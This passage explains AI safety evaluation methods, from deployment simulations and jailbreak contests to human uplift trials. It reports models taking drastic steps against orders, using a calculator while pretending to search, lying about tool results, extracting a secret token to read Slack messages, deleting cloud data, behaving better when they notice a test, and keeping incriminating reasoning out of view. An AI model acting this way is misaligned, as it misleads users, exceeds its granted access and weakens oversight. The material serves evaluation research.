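The misbehaviour also changed. In ordinary tests, GPT-5.5 lost marks largely for taking drastic steps that nobody had requested, such as emailing a regulator. It did this when it had proof of wrongdoing, had been bluntly ordered to stand down and had no human to turn to. The realistic tests never combined these conditions, so its score improved. Sonnet 4.6 did worse in the realistic tests because it went along with harmful requests when they were buried in routine work, though it would have refused them if the user had stated them openly. Realistic tests can therefore expose failures that crude ones miss,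 but may not trigger failures that occur only in unusual situations.

The win rate is a flawed measure of success because copies of the same model criticise the drafts, choose between them and then judge the result. Refinement may therefore partly teach the prober to match that model's preferences. The researchers also acknowledge that refinement gives the target some influence over its own evaluation, although they saw no sign of collusion.

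### Why evaluators still write prompts

The best argument for curated tests is that they can cover rare situations. Suppose one conversation in a million involves a serious attempt to get help with a chemical weapon. An evaluator who wanted 500 examples would have to search about 500 million conversations, and would mostly find the clumsier attempts if the skilled ones look innocent. A specialist can write 500 prompts in a few weeks, and can do it before the model has any users. For some harms, it would be indefensible to wait for real cases, for example by releasing a new chatbot and reading the logs to find out how it answers suicidal teenagers.

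A stress test uses prompts chosen for difficulty, so unlike a representative sample, it gives a distorted estimate of how often a model fails, but it helps show whether the model can fail at all. If a model explains how to make a nerve agent once in 500 attempts, it is capable of doing so, however odd the prompt was. OpenAI says that safeguard tests should use the strongest credible attack for the kind of adversary in question. Ordinary traffic is unlikely to contain such an attack.

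The security company Gray Swan gets such attacks from public contests. Its *Frontier Hazard Tracker* lists 19 contests since September 2024. In the contest that ended in November 2026, 4,508 people made 5.7 million attempts to break 26 models' safeguards. About 2.8% of attempts succeeded, and roughly a quarter of the participants succeeded at least once. In Gray Swan's separate test of chemical-weapons safeguards, a single attempt had a 1.4% chance of breaking GPT-6.2 Astra's safeguards and a 5.7% chance of breaking Gemini 4 Neon's. If attempts were independent, 50 tries at 1.4% each would give an attacker about an even chance of at least one success. Real attempts aren't independent, but the calculation shows why a low success rate per attempt offers limited protection against a persistent attacker.

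Gray Swan keeps its benchmark items private so they stay out of training data. This slows leakage but may not prevent it, because testing a commercial model usually means sending the prompts to its developer's servers. Outsiders also can't check private prompts for the faults of public sets, such as stock wording, near-duplicates or harmless requests marked as harmful. Evaluators can reduce this problem by letting independent reviewers inspect the set confidentially, or by publishing old items after replacing them.

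## Testing a new model on real conversations

A company that already runs a chatbot can test a new model on its users' past conversations instead of writing test prompts. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, 2026) describes a method called deployment simulation, in which OpenAI replays old ChatGPT conversations with a new model to forecast how often it will misbehave in ordinary use.

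### From an old conversation to a forecast

Suppose a user told GPT-5.2 about the neighbour's barking dog and, after a few messages, asked what to put in its food. To see what GPT-5.4 would do, the team keeps the conversation up to that question, throws away GPT-5.2's answer and everything after it, and has GPT-5.4 write the next reply. The full procedure has five steps:

1. Draw a random sample of user messages from recent traffic. Keep each one together with the conversation before it, which the researchers call the prefix.
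2. Have the new model write one reply to each prefix, in a set-up as close as possible to the real product.
3. Run an automated audit over the replies to look for kinds of misbehaviour that nobody is tracking yet.
4. Add any new kinds to the list, fix a grading prompt for each kind, and let a judge model label the replies. The share it flags is the forecast.
5. After release, run the same graders on the new model's real traffic and compare.

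The last step can publicly show that the evaluation was wrong, because a forecast of 16 violations per 100,000 replies, unlike a benchmark score of 97%, is a prediction about what users will see.

The team studied the "Thinking" versions of four models (GPT-5, 5.1, 5.2 and 5.4), using about 1.3 million conversations from August 2025 to March 2026. They tracked 20 categories. Eleven cover disallowed or harmful content, such as hate or encouraging emotional dependence. The other nine mostly concern dishonesty or evasion, such as inventing a tool's results. GPT-5 Thinking graded every reply.

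The GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2 forecasts are reconstructions that the team made after those models' release. For GPT-5.4, the team registered forecasts on 6 March 2026, before release, then improved the simulation and registered new ones on 20 April, after release. Nobody on the team looked at the outcomes until the next day, so the final forecasts were blind to the results, although they weren't made entirely in advance.

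### Up or down

A developer's simplest question is whether a behaviour will become more or less common. OpenAI's usual guide is Challenging Prompts, a set of real user prompts that earlier models handled badly. In the categories covered by both the simulation and Challenging Prompts, there were 13 cases where the real rate changed by a factor of at least 1.5 between one model and the next. The simulation correctly predicted the direction of 12 of these changes (92%), and Challenging Prompts predicted 7 (54%). Across all the tracked categories, the simulation correctly predicted the direction of 84% of changes that large. When smaller changes in the shared categories are included, the simulation was right in 20 of 27 cases and Challenging Prompts in 16.

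The comparison covers only thirteen cases, and the two methods' predictions differed in just five. Three of those five were about extremism. No model failed any of the extremism prompts, so the hard set wrongly predicted no change each time. This is a real weakness of a test that every model passes, but all three cases show the same weakness. The other two cases concerned help with violent crime. Between GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4, for example, the real rate fell from 24.9 to 15.9 per 100,000 replies. The simulation predicted a fall, while the hard prompts predicted a rise.

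### The forecast of no change

The simulation also predicts actual rates. Some of the forecasts for GPT-5.4 were remarkably close and others were badly off, as these examples show (all figures are per 100,000 replies):

| Behaviour | GPT-5.2, real | GPT-5.4, forecast | GPT-5.4, real |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lying about tools | 65.0 | 198.2 | 206.8 |
| Help with violent crime | 25.0 | 15.9 | 15.9 |
| Hate | 17.9 | 25.1 | 39.0 |
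| Concealing uncertainty | 244.0 | 339.0 | 246.8 |
| Fabricated facts | 267.7 | 127.2 | 322.3 |
| Calculator hacking | 11.0 | 1.7 | 35.2 |

OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) gives a median forecast error of 1.5×. For a behaviour that occurs 10 times per 100,000 replies, an error of that size means a forecast of 15 or 6.7 per 100,000.

Over 60 pairs of category and model, the forecasts and the real rates had a correlation of 0.91 on a logarithmic scale. A high correlation is easy to achieve here because the real rates vary widely, from about 2 to more than 300 per 100,000 for GPT-5.4. Any forecast in which fabricated facts are common and extremism is rare will correlate highly with them. For GPT-5.4 alone, the correlation calculated from the published rates is about 0.88 for the simulation and 0.87 for reusing GPT-5.2's rates as the forecast.

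Williams and colleagues had registered a test of the simulation against the forecast that nothing changes. They scored each forecast by how unlikely the observed counts were under it. The simulation did better in 11 of the 20 categories, but its average score was slightly worse (p = 0.66), so the test gave no evidence that it beats the "no change" forecast. Compared with that forecast, it did worst on fabricated facts, followed by calculator hacking.

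The researchers point out that the simulation beat a forecast of no change mostly where it matters. It had the smaller error in 8 of the 11 categories whose rate changed by at least 1.5×, compared with 3 of the 9 that changed less. But a developer can't tell before release which categories will change. Selecting them afterwards also biases the comparison, since a forecast of no change is bound to be off by at least 1.5× in every one of them.

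Even so, a forecast of no change can never warn a developer that a behaviour will become more common. The rate of lying about tools more than tripled from GPT-5.2 to GPT-5.4, and the simulation predicted the new rate almost exactly. A developer might well accept several mediocre forecasts to get one that catches an increase like this.

The simulation also gave better rate estimates than the hard prompts in 6 of 9 categories (p = 0.047). The researchers don't treat this result as confirmation, because they corrected an error in the hard-prompt estimates after seeing the outcomes. The correction made the hard prompts look better.

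### Calculator hacking

The worst forecast was for calculator hacking, a behaviour that first appeared in GPT-5.1. The model uses its web browser tool to do a calculation while acting as if it had searched for something. OpenAI classes this as reward hacking, or exploiting a flaw in how training scores a model. The result may well be correct, but the response misleads the user about where it came from.

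Calculator hacking was the only significant new kind of misalignment that the team knew of in ChatGPT traffic over the period, and their automated audit of a simulated GPT-5.1 would have found it before release. This is encouraging, but it is only one example, and the behaviour was fairly common and found in hindsight. For GPT-5.4, the audit of real traffic found nothing new. The researchers conclude that no new kind of misalignment occurred more than about 3 times per 100,000, assuming the audit catches anything that appears ten times in the sample. The main evidence for that assumption is the calculator hacking result.

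The simulation predicted that calculator hacking would become rarer with GPT-5.4, at 1.7 cases per 100,000 replies. In reality it rose to 35.2, about 21 times the forecast. To find out why forecasts fail, Williams and colleagues ran a further simulation after release, in which GPT-5.4 replied to prefixes from its own traffic. This splits the error into two factors:

forecast / real rate = (rate on GPT-5.2 prefixes / rate on GPT-5.4 prefixes) × (rate on GPT-5.4 prefixes / real rate)

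The first factor measures the effect of using old traffic, because only the conversations differ while the model and the simulated environment stay the same. The second uses conversations from the same traffic, so it measures the difference between the simulation and the real product.

With a perfect environment, using old traffic would have caused an error of at most about 2.5× in any category, which is less than one might expect. For calculator hacking, the environment must therefore account for a factor of at least eight. The researchers suspect the main cause was that they generated the replies with different software from the one that serves ChatGPT. They have since fixed this.

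OpenAI's fixes to the simulation have made its past accuracy harder to check. OpenAI published estimates for GPT-5.5 in April 2026, but by July it had changed the pipeline too much to compare them fairly with the real rates, according to its *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026). The card instead reports how well a simulation of GPT-5.5 on its own traffic matched the real rates. The median error was 1.2× for disallowed content and 1.5× for misaligned behaviour. The card also compares simulations of the new and old models, so that some of the pipeline's faults cancel out. The simulation of GPT-5.6 Sol, the largest model in that release, showed no calculator hacking, though this is only mildly reassuring after the GPT-5.4 forecast.

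The conversations also change over time. In the typical category, the rate of misbehaviour varied more from week to week under a single model than it did between successive models, possibly in part because ChatGPT's standing instructions changed. The researchers sampled from a long period, but now think the most recent traffic would have been a better choice.

### Conversations that don't look like tests

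Real prompts should also make it harder for a model to recognise a test. Williams and colleagues gave GPT-5.2 transcripts of its own behaviour and asked whether each came from real use or from an evaluation. It labelled 5.4% of real conversations and 5.1% of simulated ones as evaluations, compared with between 98.9% and 100% of conventional tests.

To identify tests, GPT-5.2 mostly relied on obvious clues, such as exam-style questions or a request to produce a file called solution.py. Many of the real conversations it misclassified as tests involved users trying out the model or asking for help with school assignments.

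The model's written reasoning showed a similar pattern. Mentions of being in an alignment test appeared in 0.018% of real conversations, compared with 1.2% to 26.8% in two groups of alignment tests. Reasoning about graders or oversight appeared in 0.12% of real conversations and in 62% to 76% of the alignment tests. The rates in simulation were within a factor of 2.6 of the real ones on every measure.

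The conventional tests were easy to beat, though, because they included a mathematics competition and a well-known coding benchmark, which nobody had tried to disguise. OpenAI notes that many of its usual tests also come from real traffic and don't have this problem. GPT-5.2 was also continuing conversations that contained its own earlier replies. In an actual forecast, those replies would be in its predecessor's style, which might look strange to the new model.

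### When the model can act

A chatbot's reply can be graded as text, but an agent also edits files, runs commands and sends requests. Running an unreleased agent on live systems could cause the damage the test is meant to predict, and nobody can fully recreate the outside world as it was on the day of the original task. OpenAI therefore has another language model simulate each tool's output.

Williams and colleagues tried this on about 120,000 sessions of OpenAI employees using Codex, the company's coding agent. They gave the tool simulator four aids: the original session, a copy of the code from that time, a database of past tool calls with their results, and read-only access to network services. They then showed a judge model the real continuation and a simulated one and asked it to pick the real one. The judge chose the simulated one 11.6% of the time when the simulator had no aids and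 49.5% of the time when it had all four, compared with the 50% expected from random guessing.

That result is close to ideal, but the team had spent eight rounds tuning the simulator and the judge against each other, and both were GPT-5.4. When GPT-5.6 Sol acted as judge in later releases, it picked the simulated version about 42% of the time.

OpenAI now uses these simulations when it releases models. In July, the simulations indicated that GPT-5.6 Sol would take seriously unwanted actions, such as deleting cloud data without asking, more often than GPT-5.5. Monitoring of Sol's use inside the company showed an increase of similar size. In September, OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) compared GPT-6 Astra with GPT-5.6 Sol on 54,218 tasks. The monitor flagged serious misbehaviour 34 times for Astra and 73 times for Sol, a difference unlikely to be due to chance. In one flagged case,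 a user asked Astra to investigate duplicate notifications, and it extracted a secret token from a running service and used the token to read Slack messages.

Astra may have behaved better partly because it noticed the simulation. Its reasoning showed awareness of being evaluated in 9.6% of the tasks, compared with 2.8% for Sol and 0.76% in the original traffic. OpenAI gives the comparison with the original traffic less weight because several models produced that traffic. It also reports that Astra still received about 57% fewer serious flags on tasks where neither model voiced awareness. Those were most of the tasks, so voiced awareness can't explain the improvement, though unvoiced suspicion still could.

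Even convincing simulated tools don't test the real systems they stand in for. *Screen Before You Serve* (2026) describes how the digital bank Nubank checks customer-service agents before release. The bank replaces any tool that changes something with one that returns a made-up response in the right format. This caught failed tool calls and a faulty server configuration, but it would not show if the real payment system paid a correctly formatted refund twice.

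### Public conversations as a substitute

Researchers outside the AI companies can't sample ChatGPT's traffic, but they can use WildChat, a public dataset of about a million conversations from April 2023 to May 2024. Participants got free access to GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 and explicitly agreed to the release of their chats. Williams and colleagues replayed 100,000 of these conversations with GPT-5.1, 5.2 and 5.4.

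Estimates based on WildChat had an average error of 2.44×, compared with 1.75× for those based on recent private traffic. The WildChat estimates were also right about which of two models would do better in a category 63.9% of the time, where guessing would give 50%. That is surprisingly good for conversations two or three years old, but a buyer choosing between two models this way would be wrong more than a third of the time.

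*Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?* (Sheahan and Carroll, 2026) extended the test to five OpenAI models. Predicted and real rates had a correlation of 0.65, and 95% of predictions were within a factor of about 11. The old prompts can also reveal a new model's own faults. GPT-5.1 showed calculator hacking on WildChat prompts at about its real rate, although no model did this when the conversations took place.

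It did much worse on the six categories most closely tied to agents' work, such as lying about tools. Sheahan and Carroll report errors in these categories about 37 times those in the others. That is hard to reconcile with their average error of 3.6× across all the misalignment categories, most of which are among the six, so a few extreme cases may explain the discrepancy. A weakness in these categories is still plausible, because about two-thirds of the conversations in their sample had at most two user messages, and 3% contained only a greeting.

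Outsiders usually can't read a model's full reasoning either. When Williams and colleagues hid this reasoning from the grader, the average error on misaligned behaviour rose from 2.5× to 3.1×, which was not a statistically significant difference. Accuracy fell much more for concealed uncertainty, where the grader needs the reasoning to judge whether the model was uncertain.

A public dataset also allows comparisons between companies. Sheahan and Carroll ran 10,000 WildChat prompts through 15 models from four AI developers and used GPT-5.4 to flag responses as misaligned. For the 11 models that also had published scores from Petri, the automated testing tool, the WildChat and Petri rankings were almost identical (a rank correlation of 0.97).

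Results from WildChat's everyday chats and Petri's invented high-stakes scenarios agree surprisingly well. Sheahan and Carroll suggest that results on WildChat may reflect a general tendency towards safe behaviour, or that ordinary faults such as hallucination may largely drive Petri's overall score. They don't know which explanation is right. OpenAI's judge may also have been biased towards OpenAI's models. Repeating the comparison with another OpenAI judge hardly changed the ranking, but this doesn't rule out such a bias.

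### Whose conversations, and who may look

People tell chatbots about their illnesses, marriages and legal trouble, so replaying their messages raises privacy concerns that invented prompts don't. For the ChatGPT studies, OpenAI used only conversations from users who allow it to use their data to improve its models. Software first removed account identifiers and identifying details, and the researchers published only aggregate figures. These protections are sensible, but a person with an unusual enough story may still be recognisable without their name. A general permission to improve models is also less specific than what WildChat's participants agreed to, though WildChat makes its conversations public.

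Protecting privacy also changes what the test measures. The ChatGPT sample excludes users who refuse permission, temporary chats, business accounts, API use and conversations with file attachments. If people switch to a temporary chat before they discuss something sensitive, the forecasts will miss some of the conversations in which a bad answer would do the most harm.

Outsiders therefore have to trust the company's account of its own traffic. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) notes that independent auditors in other industries normally draw extensively on non-public information, but that even the best outside assessments of AI do not. As a compromise, an auditor could supply the graders and the sampling plan, and the company could run them on its own servers under supervision. Sheahan and Carroll propose a less intrusive approach, in which companies check open datasets against their private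 traffic and publish how well the two match.

### Grading errors and missing conversations

Using real prompts doesn't make the labels more accurate. A judge model labels misbehaviour both in the forecast and in the check after release, so its consistent errors won't show up as a failed forecast. If it misses half of all harassment, the forecast rate can match the rate measured after release even though both are half the true rate.

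False alarms are a particular problem at such low rates. A grader that wrongly flags one harmless reply in 10,000 produces about 10 false alarms per 100,000 replies, more than twice the measured rate of extremism for GPT-5.4. OpenAI acknowledges that its labels may be imprecise for rare behaviours. Having people check a sample of flagged and unflagged replies would help, as it does with any judge model.

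The graders for misaligned behaviour also read the model's reasoning. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra is less likely than GPT-5.6 Sol to include incriminating information in its reasoning. Some of the fall from 73 serious flags to 34 could therefore be because the reasoning reveals less, rather than because the model behaves better.

Each simulation covers only one reply, and the old model wrote the replies before it. The simulation could therefore miss a new model's tendency to draw a lonely user into dependence gradually, over 30 messages. In early experiments, Williams and colleagues saw no meaningful gain from simulating several turns. But the simulation predicted 10.6 cases of encouraging emotional reliance per 100,000 replies for GPT-5.4, and the real figure was 32.1. Other faults in the simulation may explain the underestimate.

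The method also misses most rare harms. OpenAI says it can't be expected to measure anything that happens less than once in 200,000 messages. A disaster that occurs once in 10 million conversations has only about a 10% chance of appearing in a sample of one million. Statistical shortcuts may help. In *Predicting rare LLM failures with 30× fewer rollouts*, Pernice and Aranguri use a less safe version of a small model to estimate the original model's rare failures.

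More past conversations won't help test uses that don't exist yet. If a new release lets ChatGPT make phone calls, last month's traffic won't include users asking it to call someone and pretend to be their bank.

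## Measuring what people can do with a model

Replaying real conversations still requires a grader to decide whether each reply is harmful. Another kind of test measures what people can do with the model. In *Evaluating Human-AI Safety*, Vaccaro, Song and colleagues (2026) propose measuring harmful capability uplift, which is how much a model increases a person's ability to cause harm beyond what existing tools already allow.

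For the item about the neighbour's dog, raters disagreed about whether naming a common antihistamine was unsafe. An uplift study would instead test whether people with the chatbot are better able to drug a dog than people with a search engine. They probably aren't, because ordinary pet-care websites name the same drug.

### The argument for uplift

Vaccaro and colleagues reason roughly as follows:

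1. Current safety tests judge a model's outputs. Benchmarks score them, raters label them, and red-teamers stop once they have provoked a harmful one.
2. The content of an output doesn't show how much danger it adds. The user might find the same information elsewhere, or might be unable to act on it.
3. What people achieve with a model also depends on how they use it, including whether they ask good follow-up questions and notice its mistakes.
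4. To find out how much harm a model enables, evaluators therefore have to compare people who use it with people who don't.

The second premise is convincing for instructions but not for insults, where the text itself does the harm. The third is a factual claim that experiments can test. The conclusion also fits what AI companies have promised to check. OpenAI, for example, has said it will track whether its models give novices "meaningful counterfactual assistance" with biological threats, and an unsafe rate doesn't measure that. Vaccaro and colleagues still consider benchmarks and red-teaming essential, and want uplift studies to supplement them.

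### Designing an uplift study

The evaluator first chooses a population, such as people with no laboratory training, and randomly assigns each person to work with or without the model. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) explains why random assignment matters. If people chose for themselves, the most motivated might choose the model, and their motivation could explain their success. Random assignment tends to balance such differences between the groups.

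The comparison group keeps its ordinary tools, such as a search engine. Otherwise, the measured benefit of the model would include help that people could already get from a search engine. Vaccaro and colleagues also recommend testing the model alone on the task, to show whether people add anything to its answers or just pass them on.

Evaluators cannot ethically ask participants to build a weapon, so participants work on a safe stand-in task that needs similar skills. Evaluators also need an outcome score, such as the share of people who finish the task.

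### 30% without the model, 42% with it

Suppose an evaluator randomly assigns 200 people to two groups of 100. In the group with ordinary tools, 30 people complete the stand-in task, and in the group with the model, 42 do. The difference is 12 percentage points, with a standard error of

√(0.30 × 0.70 / 100 + 0.42 × 0.58 / 100) ≈ 0.067

or 6.7 points. The 95% confidence interval is 12 ± 1.96 × 6.7, which runs from about −1 to 25 points. The model may have made no difference, or it may have nearly doubled the success rate.

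Researchers would usually call this result "not significant", which is easy to misread as "safe". Vaccaro and colleagues argue that missing a real danger is worse than raising a false alarm, so they want studies large enough to have a 95% chance of detecting the smallest effect that matters. For a true difference of 12 percentage points from a base of 30%, that takes about 410 people per group. They also say that anyone claiming safety should have evidence that the effect lies within limits fixed in advance.

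Their main measure is a ratio:

U = success rate with the model / success rate without it

Here U is 0.42 / 0.30 = 1.4, with a 95% interval from about 0.96 to 2.0. The ratio is easy to understand but depends heavily on the base rate. Vaccaro and colleagues give a U of 5 as an example of an effect worth detecting, but from a base of 30%, U could not exceed 3.3 even if everyone succeeded. A rise from 0.1% to 0.5% gives a U of 5 but means only four more successes per 1,000 people.

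If nobody succeeds without the model and somebody succeeds with it, U is infinite. Vaccaro and colleagues treat this as a sign of a new capability that deserves the closest scrutiny, but it can easily happen by chance in a small study. If the true success rate is 1% both with and without the model, a study with 100 people per group has a 23% chance of producing an infinite U. Evaluators should therefore report both success rates, not just their ratio.

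### Novices at the bench and at the keyboard

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) studied 153 people with little or no laboratory experience. They spent eight weeks in the summer of 2025 attempting, without human guidance, biology tasks that represented the laboratory work of producing a virus from a known genetic sequence. The study randomly assigned 76 of them to use the internet alone. The other 77 could also use leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with some of the usual safeguards switched off.

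The main outcome was completing all three core tasks. Four people with models did so (5.2%), compared with five without (6.6%). The 95% interval for the ratio runs from 0.24 to 2.62, so the models could have more than doubled the success rate or cut it by three-quarters. Hong and colleagues had planned for success rates of about 19% and 40%. They calculate that, with so few successes, the trial had only a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds.

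The models may have helped with parts of the work. In the cell culture task (keeping cells alive and growing), 68.8% of participants succeeded with models and 55.3% without. The 95% interval for this difference, calculated as in the invented example, runs from about −2 to 29 points. The model group also had a higher completion rate on 21 of the 22 intermediate steps the team tracked. One of the trial's senior authors, writing for the evaluation group METR (2026), reports that the overall result surprised most experts and led several people to lower their risk estimates somewhat.

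A study with models from the same period found much more uplift on computer-based tasks. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026) gave 57 novices difficult biology questions and programming tasks, allowing up to 13 hours for the longest. Accuracy was about 5% with the internet alone and just over 17% with models. The paper reports that novices with models were 4.16 times more accurate, but that is an odds ratio, and the accuracies differ by a factor of about 3.4. Assignment was only partly random, because the ten people who answered the written questions alternated between the two conditions in a fixed order.

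Models working alone often did better than novices using them. On one molecular biology test, the models scored 0.49 and the assisted novices 0.25. This supports the premise that a model's own score doesn't show what people can do with it. The results also depend heavily on the stand-in task. Across the two studies, the benefit of using a model was much clearer when novices answered questions than when they did laboratory work.

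### Somebody still has to define success

Uplift studies still need labels. Zhang, Knight and colleagues scored participants against the benchmarks' answer keys, which are gold labels. Hong and colleagues relied more on instruments, such as a machine that counts living cells, and the staff who assessed the samples didn't know which group had produced them. But the researchers had to decide what counted as success. They changed some thresholds after the trial began, and one after it ended, though before they knew who had been in which group.

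A later dispute over one label changed the interpretation of the trial. In one task, participants had to choose the right materials before starting the practical work. Hong and colleagues recorded 56 people in the model group as having requested the right ones, but only 12 finished the task, which suggested that most lacked practical skill. *Why didn’t LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* (Rodriguez, Mak and colleagues, November 2026) examined what people had used in their last attempt. Many had requested both right and wrong materials and then used the wrong ones. Only 29 had chosen materials and a method that could have worked. Counting only those 29 raises the success rate for the practical step from 21% to 41%. So part of the failure may have come from the models' bad advice, which better models could fix.

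Expert judgement matters even more when nobody can carry out the task. In *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models*, Gupta, Mohanty and colleagues (2026) had 527 non-experts write plans for attacks with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, with or without an unreleased model. A pool of 67 experts graded the plans without knowing who had used the model. Each plan received four to six sets of ratings, which the team averaged. If two experts' scores were at least three points apart on an 11-point scale, an adjudicator also rated the plan.

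This applies the usual process of guidelines, raters and aggregation to plans instead of chatbot replies. The experts estimated how likely each plan was to succeed, but no one could check those estimates by carrying out the plans. If the experts consistently overrate well-written plans, a model that improves the writing will appear to provide uplift.

The team defined "material" uplift as an improvement of at least 10% of a scale's range that remained statistically significant after a correction for multiple comparisons. The model met this threshold for one of the four kinds of weapon, but no longer did so after the developers added safeguards. Vaccaro and colleagues warn that strict corrections of this kind can hide real risks, so a different team could reasonably have set a lower threshold.

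### Slow studies of fast-changing models

The laboratory trial cost $1.9 million, and four people worked on it for more than a year. According to METR, developers released four leading models while it was running. Building a major biology benchmark costs a comparable amount, but a benchmark can be rerun on the next model, whereas an uplift study needs new participants. Rodriguez and colleagues found that models from 2026 no longer make several of the mistakes that misled people in the trial, so its result is weak evidence about current models.

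Evaluators could use benchmarks between human trials. METR proposes running trials about every six months to check whether benchmark scores still predict what people can do with a model. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest using a regression to estimate a new model's uplift from its benchmark scores, and running new human trials when the estimate crosses a threshold. Evaluators don't have much data to fit such a regression yet. Vaccaro and colleagues' review lists nine earlier evaluations, and only five of them report a ratio.

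The comparison group is also getting harder to define. In *RCTs for Frontier AI Governance*, Paskov, Wei and colleagues (2026) interviewed 16 people who had run or were running uplift studies, and several said that AI is now part of everyday tools. Hong and colleagues had to block the AI summaries in search engines, so their comparison group searched the internet in a way that most people no longer do. Participants in such a group may also secretly use a chatbot, which would make the measured uplift too small. In the laboratory trial, only four of the 76 people without models admitted to occasional use.

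Letting the comparison group use last year's AI would be more realistic, but the study would then measure only the new model's improvement over the older one. Suppose three successive models raise the success rate from 30% to 34%, then 38%, then 42%. If each study compares a new model with the previous one, it finds an uplift of only 4 points, and no study reports the total of 12. A developer deciding whether to release the latest model may care about its 4-point uplift, but a government tracking the overall danger needs to know the total increase.

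### From the stand-in to a real attack

Evaluators can't recruit terrorists. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a reporting standard for evaluations of chemical and biological risk, points out that they have to assume which characteristics of attackers matter and recruit people who share them. Students paid by the hour may be less skilled than a committed attacker or give up sooner.

The tasks also differ from real attacks. Participants in the laboratory trial had a fully equipped workspace and didn't have to obtain materials. They also did the stages as separate tasks and never had to combine them. These simplifications probably raised success rates in both groups, but they could have made the uplift look either larger or smaller. One person interviewed by Paskov and colleagues warned that finding no uplift on one route to harm doesn't rule out uplift on untested routes.

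Vaccaro and colleagues propose testing whether uplift on one task predicts uplift on similar tasks. Their paper gives inconsistent thresholds for how good the prediction must be: an R² above 0.25 in one place and a correlation of 0.25 in another, which is an R² of only about 0.06. More fundamentally, researchers can run this check only between tasks that are safe enough to try, so they still have to assume that uplift on the most realistic safe task predicts uplift on the dangerous one.

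Trials may also underestimate what a determined user could do. METR notes that 40% of the participants with access to models never uploaded a photo to get help with their experiments. Practice could improve participants' results even if the model stayed the same.

Because of these uncertainties, some researchers doubt that a study should aim for a yes-or-no answer. *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* (2025) argues that uplift studies should describe how AI changes people's behaviour instead of pursuing statistical power. The reanalysis by Rodriguez and colleagues supports this view, since it used transcripts and notebooks to explain failures that the success rates couldn't. But a developer can't learn from a description alone how much a model raises the chance of success, so a good study also needs statistical power.

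### Harms without a task

Uplift is of little use for measuring many of the harms in DICES-350. When a chatbot insults a user or doesn't challenge a racist premise, the user usually isn't trying to do anything harmful, so there are no success rates to compare. Vaccaro and colleagues designed the measure for malicious tasks and determined users.

Randomised trials can measure other effects, including those on wellbeing. A trial could test whether months of talking to a chatbot make lonely people more isolated. The effect of a single insulting reply would be much harder to detect among everything else that happens in a person's week. Even a trial that found no lasting effect on anyone's wellbeing wouldn't settle whether a company should let its chatbot mock a religion.

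## Dividing effort between label quality, coverage and realism

Few teams could afford a study like the laboratory trial with novices. A more typical team can pay for perhaps 3,000 human ratings. Money spent on careful labels can't be spent on more test prompts or more realistic ones, so the team has to decide which kind of error it most wants to reduce.

### More items or more raters

Suppose each rater calls an item unsafe (1) or safe (0), and the score is the average of all the ratings. With N items and K raters per item,

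variance of the score = between-item variance / N + within-item variance / (NK)

Between-item variance measures how much items differ in the share of people who would call them unsafe. Within-item variance measures how much people disagree about the same item. Adding raters reduces only the sampling error that comes from disagreement, while adding items reduces the error from both sources.

If the two variances are 0.04 and 0.16, the team could split its 3,000 ratings like this (standard errors in percentage points):

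| Items × raters | Error in the overall unsafe rate | Error in one item's share of "unsafe" votes |
|---|---|---|
| 3,000 × 1 | 0.8 | 40 |
| 1,000 × 3 | 1.0 | 23 |
| 300 × 10 | 1.4 | 13 |
| 100 × 30 | 2.1 | 7 |

A team that only wants to estimate the unsafe rate should rate as many items as it can. If it wants to know whether people disagree about a particular joke, it needs about 30 raters for that joke, since three are nearly useless.

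The table treats new items as free. If each new item costs as much as c ratings, the number of raters that gives the most precise unsafe rate is

K = √(c × within-item variance / between-item variance)

With c = 9, K = √(9 × 4) = 6. The budget then buys 200 items with six raters each, for a standard error of 1.8 points. With one rater per item, it would buy 300 items, and the standard error would be 2.6 points. A long conversation written by a clinician may cost far more than nine crowd ratings, in which case it makes sense to collect more ratings for each conversation.

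### What the simulations found

In *Forest vs Tree*, Pandita, Korn and colleagues (2025) studied the same trade-off for comparing two models. They fitted a simulator to five datasets with several human ratings per item, including DICES-350. The simulator generates simulated human ratings and the answers of two artificial models. Model A answers exactly as people do, while part of model B's answers is random noise. They then looked for the smallest budget at which a statistical test could detect that A was better.

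The answer depended on how they scored the models. They scored accuracy against the majority label, and "total variation", which measures how far a model's spread of answers is from the human spread. With 30% noise in model B, the smallest sufficient budgets were:

| Dataset | Accuracy against the majority | Total variation |
|---|---|---|
| DICES-350 | 1,000 ratings, 1 per item | 500 ratings, 80 per item |
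| Toxicity (social media comments) | 2,500 ratings, 1 per item | 1,000 ratings, 120 per item |
| D3code (offensiveness, 21 countries) | 2,500 ratings, 2 per item | 1,000 ratings, 140 per item |

*Building better AI benchmarks* (Korn and Welty, 2026) concludes that three to five raters per item are often too few, and that about 1,000 well-divided ratings can be enough. This seems right for measuring the range of opinion, but the table suggests that three to five raters are usually too many for measuring accuracy against a majority label.

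At 80 ratings per item, the budget of 500 ratings for DICES-350 covers only six conversations. Six are enough in the simulator because model B's noise affects every item. Real models tend to fail on particular subjects, and six conversations would miss most subjects. The result shows how many ratings a comparison needs once the items represent the material well, which a safety team can't assume. Pandita and colleagues also say that they haven't validated the results with newly collected data.

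Both the formula and this simulator assume that each item gets its own fresh raters. In practice, one strict rater can affect many items, as in DICES-350. Suppose that raters' personal unsafe rates typically differ from the average by 10 points. If the same three people rate all 1,000 items, the standard error rises from 1.0 point to almost 6. If the same 30 people each rate all of 100 items, the standard error is 2.8, so this split is now better, although it looked worse when every item had fresh raters. Spreading the 1,000 × 3 ratings evenly over 300 people reduces that design's error to about 1.1. Recruiting more people and giving each fewer items to rate is often the cheapest improvement available.

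Pandita, Korn and colleagues (2026), in *Improving Reproducibility in Evaluation through Multi-Level Annotator Modeling*, looked for this effect by resampling real raters. In the Toxicity data, the same raters had judged comments in batches of 20. Separating the models on accuracy took 500 ratings when the resampling ignored these batches and 2,500 when it kept them together.

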